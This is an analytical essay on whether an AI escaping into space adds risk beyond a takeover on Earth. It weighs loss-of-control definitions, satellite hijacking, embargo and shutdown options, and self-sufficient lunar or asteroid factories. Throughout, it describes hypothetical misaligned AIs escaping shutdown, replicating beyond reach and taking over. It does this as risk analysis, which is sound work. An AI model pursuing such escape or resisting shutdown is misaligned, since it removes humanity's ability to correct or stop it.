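# Whether an AI's Escape into Space Adds Risk Beyond a Takeover on Earth

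## The worry about AI leaving Earth, and the terms it uses

In the literature on AI risk, off-world escape is a scenario in which an AI system comes to run on hardware beyond Earth that people can neither command nor destroy, and that the AI can keep working without their help. Nothing in space in 2026 comes close to this. The scenario still attracts attention because most plans for dealing with an AI that has gone wrong assume that people can reach its machines.

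On Earth, governments can shut down the computers an AI runs on. The computers need electricity and network connections, and they sit in staffed buildings on some country's territory. Police can arrest the staff, soldiers can seize the building, and a utility can cut the power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) names five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. The responses it proposes start with closer monitoring and isolation, go on to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and end with switching off power and production for everybody. That last step could do catastrophic damage, since life-support equipment runs on the same grid, but it is possible on Earth. It would not be possible against machines in deep space,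 because they would draw power from their own solar panels. They would also have no staff to arrest, and a spacecraft sent after them would need more than half a year to get even as far as Mars.

The online essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* states the worry most plainly. It describes a scenario with several superintelligent AIs, in which the friendly ones answer to companies, police forces, armies and governments that lack the mandate or the wish to settle space. A hostile AI escapes into space, uses the material and energy there, and eventually grows strong enough to attack a defenseless Earth.

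The counterargument is that an AI would need rockets, factories, mines and chip plants on Earth, and some way to keep governments from interfering, before it could build up industry in space unopposed. An AI with all of that has already taken over much of Earth, so its expansion into space would be a result of the catastrophe rather than a separate cause of it.

The words "with nobody stopping it" matter because an activity can go unopposed when others permit it, don't notice it, choose not to act, or are unable to act. Only the last of these looks much like defeat. The counterargument is also narrower than the question people often use it to answer. It is that space is not a separate route, meaning a path to catastrophe on which no takeover of Earth comes first. Someone could accept this in full and still worry that machines in space would make a takeover on Earth both more likely and harder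 to undo.

### What the terms mean

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what the people who built or instructed it intended. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of the human population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm and people were the main obstacle to the goal. A misaligned AI is not necessarily powerful, and one with no means of acting on the world may do little damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment as an open scientific problem, so people debating the risk from AI in space cannot assume that the AIs will be well behaved.

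Definitions of loss of control vary more. The same report counts as loss of control any scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be no clear way to regain control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing definitions and finds that they differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, does not imply that it is. The paper's own scheme places scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Mild events that people can easily contain are "deviation", grave ones that people can contain with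 great difficulty are "bounded" loss of control, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A move off Earth mainly affects persistence, because the same AI with the same goals becomes harder to stop once its hardware is out of reach, however much harm it does.

The broad sense of "loss of control" works best for the argument about space. In this sense, people have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, stop or replace it, whether or not it rules anything. For example, they would have lost control of a system that copied itself onto rented servers in thirty countries faster than anyone could find and delete the copies, even if it had no army or factory. *The Singapore Consensus* lists autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the precursors that researchers now track, and adds that people might also cause a loss of control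 deliberately, by releasing a highly autonomous system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Gruetzemacher gives an example in which many AI systems compete for resources so fast that they drain a power grid or a financial market before anyone can step in.

A terrestrial takeover requires much more than a loss of control. The AI must gain lasting power over Earth's main industry, armed force and institutions, so that people can no longer overrule it. For example, if an AI ran the power stations, chip plants and armed drones of every large country, a parliament could vote to switch it off, but the machines would not carry out the order. Every terrestrial takeover involves a loss of control, but the copies on the rented servers show that control can be lost without a takeover. The counterargument is weakest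 if an AI could have real power off Earth without having taken over Earth, and strongest if there are no such intermediate cases.

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI that could disable every nuclear arsenal on Earth in one afternoon, and stop anyone from rebuilding them, would probably have one. The usual historical test case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, but it is a doubtful one because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army. An AI could have a decisive strategic advantage without using it to take over. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is also relative, since technology sufficient to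 conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. What an AI in space would need therefore depends on what people on Earth have by then.

An example of off-world escape would be an AI that runs on a base inside an asteroid, mines its own metal, makes its own chips and is beyond the range of any weapon. All these conditions matter, so a satellite whose operator has lost the password does not qualify, because people could still shoot it down and it would fail on its own after some years.

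### Four levels of capability beyond Earth

An AI "in space" could be doing anything from running on a borrowed processor to operating an industry there. To distinguish these cases, it helps to ask what would happen if every government turned against the AI on the same day.

The smallest presence an AI could have in space is as software on someone else's satellite. The operator would hold the encryption keys and the ground stations, and could delete the software or steer the satellite into the atmosphere. An AI might take over the command link, since the ground side of a satellite system is its weak point, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). In 2022 a single attack of this kind, on the operator Viasat, disabled thousands of modems across Europe. An AI that had locked the operator out would have sunlight, some computing power and a radio, so it could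 keep computing and transmitting. Jamming might not silence it entirely, since SpaceX used software updates to restore much of its Starlink internet service after heavy Iranian jamming in 2026.

An AI running on satellites could not repair its hardware. Forethought takes the failure rate of a large cluster of AI chips on Earth, about 9% a year, and applies it to orbit. Without replacements, 38% of the computing power would be gone after five years. The cheap silicon solar cells that such satellites would use lose about 8% of their output each year. At those rates, half the chips would be dead after a little more than seven years and half the power gone after a little more than eight, though real failure rates in orbit are uncertain and could be worse. The thrusters that hold a Starlink satellite in its orbit have a rated life of five years. Governments could also act before the hardware failed,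 since satellites are easy to see and destroy.

A foothold is working hardware beyond Earth that the AI itself controls but that may still depend on supplies from the ground. It might be a few thousand satellites, or a station on the Moon with robots and a store of spare parts. The AI could use the robots and spares to replace what broke, and shut down what it did not need, so the foothold could last much longer than a lone satellite. It would also be harder to attack. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and the satellite it destroys costs a few million, and judges that the defender of a large constellation seems to have the advantage. Debris from the strikes would also threaten the attackers' own satellites, and a nuclear explosion in orbit would damage every country's satellites.

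But that judgement assumes a defender who can launch replacements in batches. An AI whose suppliers have turned against it has no launch pads, so it cannot replace the satellites it loses. Its opponents can take their time destroying them, or stop sending rockets without using weapons at all. The AI could bargain, make threats and hope that governments changed their minds before the spares ran out, but it could not outlast a long embargo. A station on the Moon is harder to hit than a satellite but needs deliveries just as much, so distance helps the AI less than one might expect.

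An embargo would achieve nothing against a self-sufficient base, one that can repair and replace all its own parts, including chips. Engineers describe how close an industrial system is to self-sufficiency by its closure, the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make. At full closure, the AI could break off contact and carry on indefinitely, and people could stop it only with a weapon that can reach it. If none can, the base meets the definition of off-world escape. In Gruetzemacher's terms, recovery has then gone from "extremely costly" to "impossible". The framework is meant to prevent that change, and recommends designing infrastructure on Earth so that recovery always remains possible, even if extremely costly.

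Still, such a base has only secured its own survival. If it only maintains itself, it stays the same size, so people would have a fixed number of targets, and the base would have to repair each hit with capacity it also needs for upkeep. It would hold no power over Earth. Gruetzemacher allows that an out-of-control system may survive and still be contained, so long as it cannot operate freely. People who could confine the base to one asteroid might reasonably regard it as contained for as long as the blockade held.

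That reassurance no longer holds if a base can multiply by building more bases from local materials. This growth starts from a seed, the smallest set of machines that can grow into a larger industry once delivered. If the industry doubled every two years, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be about a thousand times larger after twenty years and a million times larger after forty. Governments would have to find and destroy every base, since a single surviving one could start the process again. This is the only level at which an AI that began with little could plausibly gain a decisive strategic advantage from space.

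The AI would not have that advantage at the start. A reader of *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* objected that large structures in space are fragile, that a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck an expensive structure, and that Earth would therefore win the early rounds. The author tended to agree, but answered that an AI could go further out and gather its strength there first. Both points seem right. Between the landing of the first seed and the day its descendants can match Earth, people could still end the growth if they notice it and have something that can get there. The essay concludes that defenders must gather at least enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could make from the resources they leave alone. That is a modest demand for a small seed near Earth, but an enormous one for the whole solar system.

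### Where things stand in late 2026

Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) put the number of active satellites at 17,316 on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177 belonged to Starlink. About 94% of active satellites were in low Earth orbit. Anti-satellite weapons have already worked there, and 2,650 catalogued pieces of debris from past strikes are still in orbit. Together, the active satellites weigh about 11,600 tonnes, roughly what one small cargo ship can carry. Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population "rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000"* reports a slightly earlier count of 16,819, up 29% after a year in which operators launched 4,737 satellites.

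Very few of these carry advanced AI chips. O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, reports that Starcloud-1, a satellite the size of a small fridge, took an Nvidia AI processor into orbit in November 2025. China followed on 20 September 2026 with Supercomputing-1, which processes its own pictures of the Earth. Tom's Hardware's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite* describes it as far short of an orbital data centre. Google's first test satellite went up on 1 October with four AI chips, together about as powerful as one server on the ground. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool, and the satellite will burn up in the atmosphere within about six years. SpaceX has much larger plans, with permission for a million computing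 satellites, and Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first in 2027.

All of this hardware is of the first kind, machines that a company or state owns and controls from the ground. People built all of it on Earth. The International Space Station has had a crew for more than a quarter of a century, but its spare parts still arrive by rocket, and no factory beyond Earth makes the parts it runs on.

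## The argument that a takeover on Earth must come first

The counterargument builds on the dependence of everything in space on industry on Earth, and it has three premises:

1. To expand beyond Earth until it no longer needs deliveries, an AI needs a broad industrial base on Earth, with rockets, mines, factories and chip plants.
2. To do this unopposed, it needs the power to prevent or defeat opposition.
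3. An AI with both the industry and the power already controls much of Earth.

If all three hold, a terrestrial takeover comes before any off-world escape, and space is not a separate route to catastrophe.

An invented case shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose a self-sufficient base in space takes 500 heavy launches over ten years. The launches are easy to see and count, and each one depends on a pad, a fuel plant and a factory on some government's territory. In the third year, several governments work out what the cargo is for and order the flights to stop. To continue, the AI must hold the launch sites against police and soldiers and keep the chip plants running through sanctions and power cuts for seven more years. An AI that could do this against the United States and China at once would already have nearly completed a takeover on Earth.

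Let S be an off-world escape and T a takeover on Earth. Under the premises, S requires both industry and power, and having both is sufficient for T. S therefore cannot happen without T, so P(S and not T), the probability of an escape without a takeover, is zero.

Nobody should be certain of the premises, but a little doubt about them doesn't defeat the argument. An escape without a takeover would violate at least one premise: the AI escapes without the industry, escapes without the power, or has both and still has not taken over. P(S and not T) is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these three cases. If each had a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of an escape without a takeover would be at most 0.3%. But the argument can easily fail, because one badly wrong premise is enough to make the sum large.

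The order of events matters too. Suppose an AI escapes into space in 2040 and conquers Earth from there in 2060. Both S and T have happened, so it is still true that there was no escape without a takeover. But the escape caused the takeover, which is what people who worry about space fear. The argument addresses this fear only if T means a takeover that comes before the escape.

An AI might also pursue a takeover on Earth and an escape into space at the same time. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* points out that an AI need not choose between the resources of Earth and those elsewhere, just as people destroy the habitat of chimpanzees while keeping all the land they already have. Such an AI might secure a base off Earth a year before it took over Earth, or a year after. The counterargument has to show that the takeover always comes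 first. It relies on the AI needing deliveries from Earth until the base can supply itself, but the AI could need the products of Earth's industry without having to control that industry.

### What "control" and "unopposed" have to mean

The argument is valid only if its main words keep the same meaning throughout, and "unopposed" is the most likely to shift. A company with a launch licence puts satellites into orbit unopposed without defeating anyone. If the word covers cases like this, the premise about power is false, because an AI with permission has no opposition to defeat. If "unopposed" means that nobody could stop the AI even if they tried, the premise is true, but the conclusion then applies only to an AI that nobody could stop, and not to one that people allowed to leave or failed to notice.

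The meaning of "control" shifts in a similar way. The premise about industry requires only that the AI can get rockets, metals and chips, which it could buy. Apple sells millions of phones without owning the plants that make their chips. But the conclusion is about a takeover on Earth, which means lasting power that people cannot overrule. Suppliers could cut off an AI that was only a customer, but not one that had taken over. "Much of Earth" is also vague. An AI that ran the largest launch company, two chip plants and several mines would have a large part of the space industry, but only a small part of the world economy and no army.

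Claims about hardware already in orbit have the same ambiguity. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that governments cannot easily shut down, sanction or inspect AI systems there. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be harder to steal data from than those on the ground, but easier to destroy. These claims are compatible, because JURIST's commentary is mostly about the reach of courts and regulators and Forethought's study is about weapons. Even if no court can search a satellite, it has not escaped in the sense relevant here if a missile can still hit it.

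The argument can be read consistently in two ways. On the strict reading, "unopposed" means that nobody is able to stop the AI, and "control" means power that nobody can overrule. The premises are then plausible, and the conclusion is that an AI which forces its way into space against governments trying to stop it must already have beaten them. That is true, but almost by definition. On the loose reading, "unopposed" means that nobody in fact stops the AI, and "control" includes being a customer or a tenant. The argument then covers every kind of escape, but control of Earth in this sense is not a takeover. It would be a mistake to defend the premises on the strict reading and then draw the conclusion on the loose one.

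Even the strict reading has a gap, since people might be unable to stop an AI simply because it is far away. Distance would protect a self-sufficient base inside an asteroid even if the AI did not control Earth.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that distance protects the AI only once its base is self-sufficient, because an embargo works until then. This narrows the dispute to the years between the first launch and self-sufficiency. During those years, the AI must have people's permission, keep them ignorant, or have enough force on Earth to need neither their permission nor their ignorance. It needs to have taken over only if it relies on force.

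### The closest published versions

Two comments on an online forum come close to making the counterargument. Both respond to an essay by Jordan Stone, who works on space governance and AI, about three stages of competition for the long-term future. In Stone's model, a single actor might win lasting control by dominating Earth. If nobody does, someone might win it by dominating the Solar System, and after that the galaxy. An actor would dominate the Solar System by using a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

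Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the closer of the two comments. Davidson asked whether Stone had in mind the same threat as in Davidson's own essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025). The essay describes how the country that leads in AI might come to produce over 99% of the world's output, because growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so an early lead widens. Davidson guessed that Earth has enough room for this kind of growth to give someone a decisive strategic advantage "without even going to space", but acknowledged that this might be wrong. If it is right, Davidson wrote, it is unclear that the contest for the Solar System adds much.

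A rough calculation makes the guess plausible. If two rivals start with equal output and one doubles its output seven times while the other doesn't grow, the leader ends up with 128 times as much, or more than 99% of the total. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 170,000, so energy use could double thirteen times before it matched the sunlight. Waste heat and a shortage of land would stop growth much sooner, but even 1% of the sunlight would allow six doublings, which would give the leader 98%. A real rival would grow too, however, and output does not rise exactly in step with energy use.

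*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how growth on this scale might come about in stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, then robot factories would run and build more of themselves without people, and nanotechnology would follow. According to the paper, the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. An AI at that stage would direct a great deal of industry, but the workers could still walk out. It would have a large economic role without having taken over, and anyone making the counterargument has to explain why it could not use that role to get off Earth.

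The comment about technology, by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, began as a challenge to Stone's estimate that a Dyson swarm would take more than twenty years to build. Kokotajlo started with an imagined million-tonne colony that takes Mercury apart for materials. Mercury's mass is roughly a hundred trillion times greater, or about 47 doublings, so a colony that doubled every month could finish in four years if heat and other limits did not slow it down. But a million tonnes is more than 80 times the mass of all the active satellites in orbit today. The calculation therefore leaves out building the initial colony, which would be the hardest part for an AI with few resources of its own.

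Kokotajlo then argued that if the technology exists for industry that copies itself in space, it presumably exists for industry that copies itself on Earth too, so everyone who has it will race to grow as fast as possible. A one-year delay would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would accept one. Kokotajlo compared accepting such a delay to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

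Neither comment quite amounts to the counterargument. Davidson says that someone could win on Earth without going to space, but the counterargument requires that nobody could win through space without first winning on Earth. A country may win a war without a navy and still lose one to an enemy that has a navy. Davidson's guess does support the counterargument on timing, because if growth on Earth settles the contest within a few years, there may be no time to build up off-world industry first. How much it helps depends on how fast industry can grow on Earth and in space.

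Kokotajlo's comment supports the view that an AI able to build an industry in space could also build one on Earth. But it might not be allowed to, and its activities might be watched more closely on Earth than in space. The expectation that several factions will grow side by side also weakens the argument that a takeover on Earth must come first, because many actors would then have the technology to expand into space without any of them having taken over Earth.

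In a reply to Kokotajlo, Stone wrote that a power far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by starting on a Dyson swarm, given a huge investment or enough lead time. It would help to have mines and factories in space already, and to work slowly and secretly until the project reached critical mass. Replying to Davidson, Stone suggested that whoever moved first might shut others out of space, or take the best resources and defend them. Growth in space might also give an advantage later, once growth on Earth had slowed. Stone was not confident about this, and thought the contest for the Solar System might not matter very much. Stone also wrote that the owner of a Dyson swarm should still fear a superintelligent AI on Earth. The exchange helps show where the three disagree, but they are all guessing about whether a takeover on Earth must come first.

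Davidson, Kokotajlo and Stone were discussing rival states and firms, and an AI acting for itself differs from these in ways that support both sides of the argument. A state starts with territory, taxes, an army and a recognised right to launch rockets, and a firm starts with property and contracts. A misaligned AI may have none of these, and every machine it uses belongs to somebody who can take it back. Its first steps would therefore be harder than a country's, which strengthens the counterargument.

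Other differences between an AI and a country weaken the argument. Governments know that a rival country is a rival, but they may not know that an AI's goals differ from theirs, and people may put the AI into space themselves. Forethought considers it credible that much or even most of the computing capacity built during the 2030s could be in orbit. An AI would also need to achieve less, because escaping requires only a base in space that people can neither command nor destroy, whereas a country has to become stronger than everyone else to dominate the future. And a government that settled the asteroids would still have citizens on Earth whom its enemies could threaten, while an AI could move all of its hardware off Earth.

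Nobody appears to have published the counterargument about an AI acting for itself. The essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* concerns AI directly, but it takes the opposite view and assumes the step that the counterargument denies. The hostile AI's escape into space is one of the essay's four conditions for its scenario, and the essay does not explain how the AI leaves Earth. Another condition is that the AI can then gather enough resources for a decisive weapon, such as a laser with a beam wider than Earth. The defensive AIs still protect Earth when the hostile AI leaves, so the scenario is a case of S without T. If the counterargument is right, the four conditions cannot all hold together.

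*AI takeover using space assets* examines whether a superintelligent AI could take over the world from orbit. In its scenario, the AI hacks several hundred to several thousand satellites belonging to ten or fifteen operators, and has no robots, factories or land on Earth. It can easily cause widespread disruption. It can also coerce people to some extent and gain temporary control in limited areas, but it probably cannot take over the world permanently. The loss of GPS, for example, would cost the United States only about a billion dollars a day, and less than 5% of global communication goes by satellite. Almost all infrastructure that relies on satellites has backups that could come online within hours or weeks.

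That finding supports part of the counterargument, since it suggests that an AI cannot rule Earth without industry and force on Earth. It doesn't show that an AI must rule Earth before it can have power in space. In the scenario, the AI gets its satellites by hacking, without first taking over Earth. This gives it a foothold in space but not an escape, because people can wait for the hardware to fail.

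### Three ways space could add to the risk

Space could add to the risk of permanent catastrophe by providing a separate route to it, with probability P(S and not T). It could also raise P(T), the chance of a takeover on Earth. *AI takeover using space assets* gives reasons to take this seriously. An AI with hacked satellites could gather intelligence, disrupt communications and trade on what it learned, all of which would help it take over on Earth. Space could also make a takeover harder to undo. Even if people retook every data centre and power station on Earth, the AI could return from a base they could not reach.

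The counterargument applies only to the separate route, in which an AI escapes without first taking over Earth. Even if every escape must come after a takeover, an AI that then built a base beyond anyone's reach would remove one of the ways people might have recovered.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each of the three effects can matter. It compares a world where an AI has no access to space with one where it does. "Permanent loss" means that people never regain control.

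| | No access to space | Access to space |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover on Earth | 9% | 10% |
| Share of takeovers that people reverse | 20% | 5% |
| Permanent loss after a takeover | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Permanent loss by the separate route | 0% | 0.4% |
| Total permanent loss | 7.2% | 9.9% |

The 0.4% figure for the separate route is the 4% chance that an AI gains a foothold off Earth without having taken over, multiplied by the 10% chance that such a foothold becomes an escape. The example counts every such escape as a permanent loss. This may overstate the risk from space, because a base that only kept itself running might do people on Earth little harm.

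Access to space adds 2.7 percentage points to the total. The separate route accounts for 0.4 of them. Access to space also makes a takeover one point more likely, and at the old rate of reversal 80% of takeovers would be permanent, which adds 0.8. The remaining 1.5 points arise because people reverse fewer takeovers. The share they reverse falls by 15 points, from 20% to 5%, and 15% of the 10% chance of a takeover is 1.5 points.

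In general, if p is the chance of a takeover and r is the share of takeovers that people reverse, the chance of permanent loss is p × (1 − r) + P(S and not T). The two terms can be added because P(S and not T) excludes every case in which a takeover came first. The split between likelier takeovers and permanence depends slightly on the order of calculation. If permanence is calculated first, at the old takeover rate of 9%, it accounts for 1.35 points and likelier takeovers account for 0.95. The separate route accounts for 0.4 points in either order.

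Accepting the counterargument completely would remove the 0.4 points contributed by the separate route and leave an added risk of 2.3 points. For that route to matter as much as the other two effects together, more than half of the footholds would have to become escapes, instead of one in ten.

The counterargument could matter more with different numbers. Suppose access to space lowered the chance of a takeover to 8%, because an AI with somewhere else to go had less reason to fight for Earth. The total would then be 8.0%, only 0.8 points above the world without access, and the separate route would account for half the increase.

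## How much of Earth's industry an off-world base would need

The first premise of the counterargument is that an AI depends on a broad range of industries on Earth until its machines in space can operate without deliveries. Nobody has built a self-sufficient base in space, so the evidence comes from engineering designs, most of them for the Moon. The designers largely agree on what such a base would have to make, but they differ enormously on how much machinery must first come from Earth.

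### What a base has to make

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lists 7.7 tonnes of equipment for a first landing on the Moon. Five small excavators dig up lunar soil. Two chemical plants and a refinery turn it into gases, ceramics and crude metal, another machine makes solar cells, and eight 3D printers produce parts at half a kilogram an hour each. Three humanoid robots assemble the parts. The landing also includes a power station, because the solar-cell machine needs power before it has made any cells.

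Electricity is the easiest to supply, and in the model solar power soon far exceeds demand. Metal is harder because the first lunar refineries would produce poor alloys, but designers can compensate by using more metal. Metzger and colleagues assume that the second generation of machines would weigh two and a half times as much as the first for the same work. Robots are even harder, because although the base makes their frames from the third generation on, their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth.

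Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5%, but nearly every machine on the list needs some. Closure is measured by mass, so it can make a base look more independent than it is. A base that made everything except its electronics would have 95% closure but could not finish a new excavator without a delivery of electronics.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain why the last few per cent are so hard. A factory needs tools to make its parts, and the tools have parts of their own. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of m kinds that are not yet on the list. Each of those also requires an average of m new kinds, and so on, so the full list has N(1 + m + m² + …) entries. If m is below 1, this comes to N/(1 − m), which is ten times the original list at m = 0.9 and a hundred times at m = 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list never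 ends and the factory can never make all of its own parts.

Raw materials cause a similar problem. For each chemical element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how many tonnes of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of that element for one tonne of new factory. If an element makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, and the factory recovers 93% of it, the factory must process 0.01 ÷ (0.001 × 0.93), or about 11 tonnes. The element that requires the most soil sets the total. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory, while one that used only 18 elements would need 45. In both cases the first 90% of closure takes no more than 14 tonnes, so most of the soil is processed to achieve the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary suggest that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest as "vitamin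 parts", such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

A factory also needs information closure, meaning that it can direct all of its own work. The plan by Metzger and colleagues relies on a growing and expensive workforce on Earth to steer the lunar robots, with a delay of two and a half seconds, until the robots can work alone. A capable AI could replace all of these people, but the factory would still need the parts it can't make.

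### Why chips come last

Making chips requires more new tools than almost any other industry. A plant slices a crystal of nearly pure silicon into wafers. It coats each wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the pattern into the layer below, and repeats the sequence dozens of times. Each step needs its own machines and very pure chemicals. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts and weighs roughly 150 tonnes, more than the entire 100-tonne factory that Freitas and Zachary proposed to land on the Moon.

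The supply chain also crosses many borders. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as other important links. No country makes the most advanced chips entirely from its own resources. This is the best evidence for the word "broad" in the premise.

Specialisation between countries is weaker evidence about how large a base's industry must be, because countries specialise when trade is cheaper than making everything themselves. A base that accepted worse chips could manage with simpler plants, and an excavator doesn't need a better processor than a washing machine. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have far fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but even these come near the end of their programme. Chip-printing machines appear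 only in the fourth and fifth generations of equipment, and they run on imported chips. Before that, the base has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories for them.

The AI also needs chips, which an old-fashioned lunar plant could not make, so it might bring a stock with it. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, uses an estimate that one petaflop of computing (10¹⁵ operations a second) can match a human brain. A server with eight current AI chips delivers about 30 petaflops and weighs about 130 kilograms. By that estimate, ten tonnes of servers could match more than 2,000 human brains, using about 0.9 megawatts of power. The brain estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred.

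At the failure rate of about 9% a year that Forethought gives for clusters on Earth, 45 tonnes of spares would keep those ten tonnes running for fifty years. This assumes that chips do not age in storage and fail no faster on the Moon than on Earth, and it leaves out the electronics in the robots. Even so, the weight is modest. A base with such a stock would not be self-sufficient, but an embargo might take decades to shut it down, and the AI could spend those decades trying to build a chip plant. The base could not grow very much, because every new machine would draw on the same stock.

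### What the engineering studies assume

The best-known design came from a ten-week summer study for NASA in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents it as a "strawman", a concrete proposal for others to criticise. A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. Inside the factory, one section extracts elements, another makes parts and a third assembles them, all under a roof of solar cells. The first factory is 120 metres across and grows outwards.

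The two most important numbers, 100 tonnes of seed and one year to make another 100 tonnes, are assumptions. Freitas and Zachary say they chose the mass partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much. That mass also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for factories that copied only part of themselves and 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. Some of the chemical equipment was already close to the smallest practical size.

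The growth forecast also depends on an assumption about how the designers schedule the lunar factories' work. If the first year goes to setup and each factory then builds one copy of itself a year, there are 512 factories by the end of year ten, with a total output of about 51,000 tonnes a year. If the same factories instead all work together on each new one, two of them finish the third in six months, three finish the fourth in four months, and so on. Output after ten years is then about a million tonnes a year, twenty times as much, and after 18 years it is about four billion.

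Metzger and colleagues start with a seed of equipment that cannot copy itself. It makes cruder machines, which make better ones, and over six generations the technology advances roughly from that of the 1700s to that of the present. In the slower version, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes grow into 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Both versions end with full closure. If the base could never make its own chips, deliveries from Earth would have to keep growing as the base grew.

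These results come from a spreadsheet, and some are sensitive to its inputs. Printers on sale at the time of the study made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, a third or less of the assumed rate. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. If the solar panels worked 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth would fall by more than a factor of ten. If the robots were three times slower, the launch mass would double to 83 tonnes, unless the planners allowed another six to eight years. Metzger and colleagues call the assessment "very rough" and leave out the cost of developing the technology.

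A designer can also choose simpler technology for the seed. The robots proposed in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) make their own tools using methods from the first industrial revolution and solar-heated furnaces. Without those tools, several thousand robots would need many centuries to build one large habitat. According to the paper, the self-copying lunar factories in earlier studies would need periodic supplies from Earth.

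*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the most ambitious study but gives the least detail about the seed. It examines whether humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach, powering the launches with a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Solar collectors would power the mining, and the mined metal would become more collectors, until the planet was completely dismantled after 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy lifts material into space, that half of the material is usable, and that turning it into collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

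Armstrong and Sandberg give no mass for the mining plant, but their numbers imply a large one. At those efficiencies, the sunlight on one square kilometre at Mercury would be enough to lift about 34 kilograms of rock a second, or nearly 3,000 tonnes a day. The panels alone would weigh about 3,900 tonnes if they were as heavy per square metre as the paper's orbiting mirrors. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, so finishing in 31 years means doubling every seven months. They also assume full closure, on the grounds that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task. They expect self-copying machines within "the next few millennia", and consider seeds from 30 grams up to 500 tonnes.

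The usual objection to the Mercury plan is waste heat. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that the machinery would start to melt about two decades into the process, and that keeping it cool would add decades or even millennia. This is a good reason to doubt the 31-year estimate. But even without a swarm, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight fall on Mercury, more than 8,000 times as much power as humanity uses today, and solar panels on the surface could collect part of it. An AI with a fraction of that power would not need to finish disassembling the planet to threaten people on Earth.

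Binder estimates how fast an automated industry could copy itself on Earth. He takes US data on what 398 sectors buy from one another and how much equipment each one needs, replaces all workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. After allowing for poorer ores, the replacement of fossil fuels and the time it takes to build things, he finds that the economy doubles every nine to fourteen months if it reinvests all its output, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of it. He assumes no technology beyond what it takes to automate the work.

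The model gives no minimum size, because in it an economy a thousand times smaller would grow at the same rate. In practice, a chip plant can't be built at a thousandth of its normal size. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says that chips should not hold growth back, because they are a small share of the capital growth requires and extra production can make up for long waits. That is plausible on Earth, which already has chip plants, but the difficulty on the Moon is building the first one.

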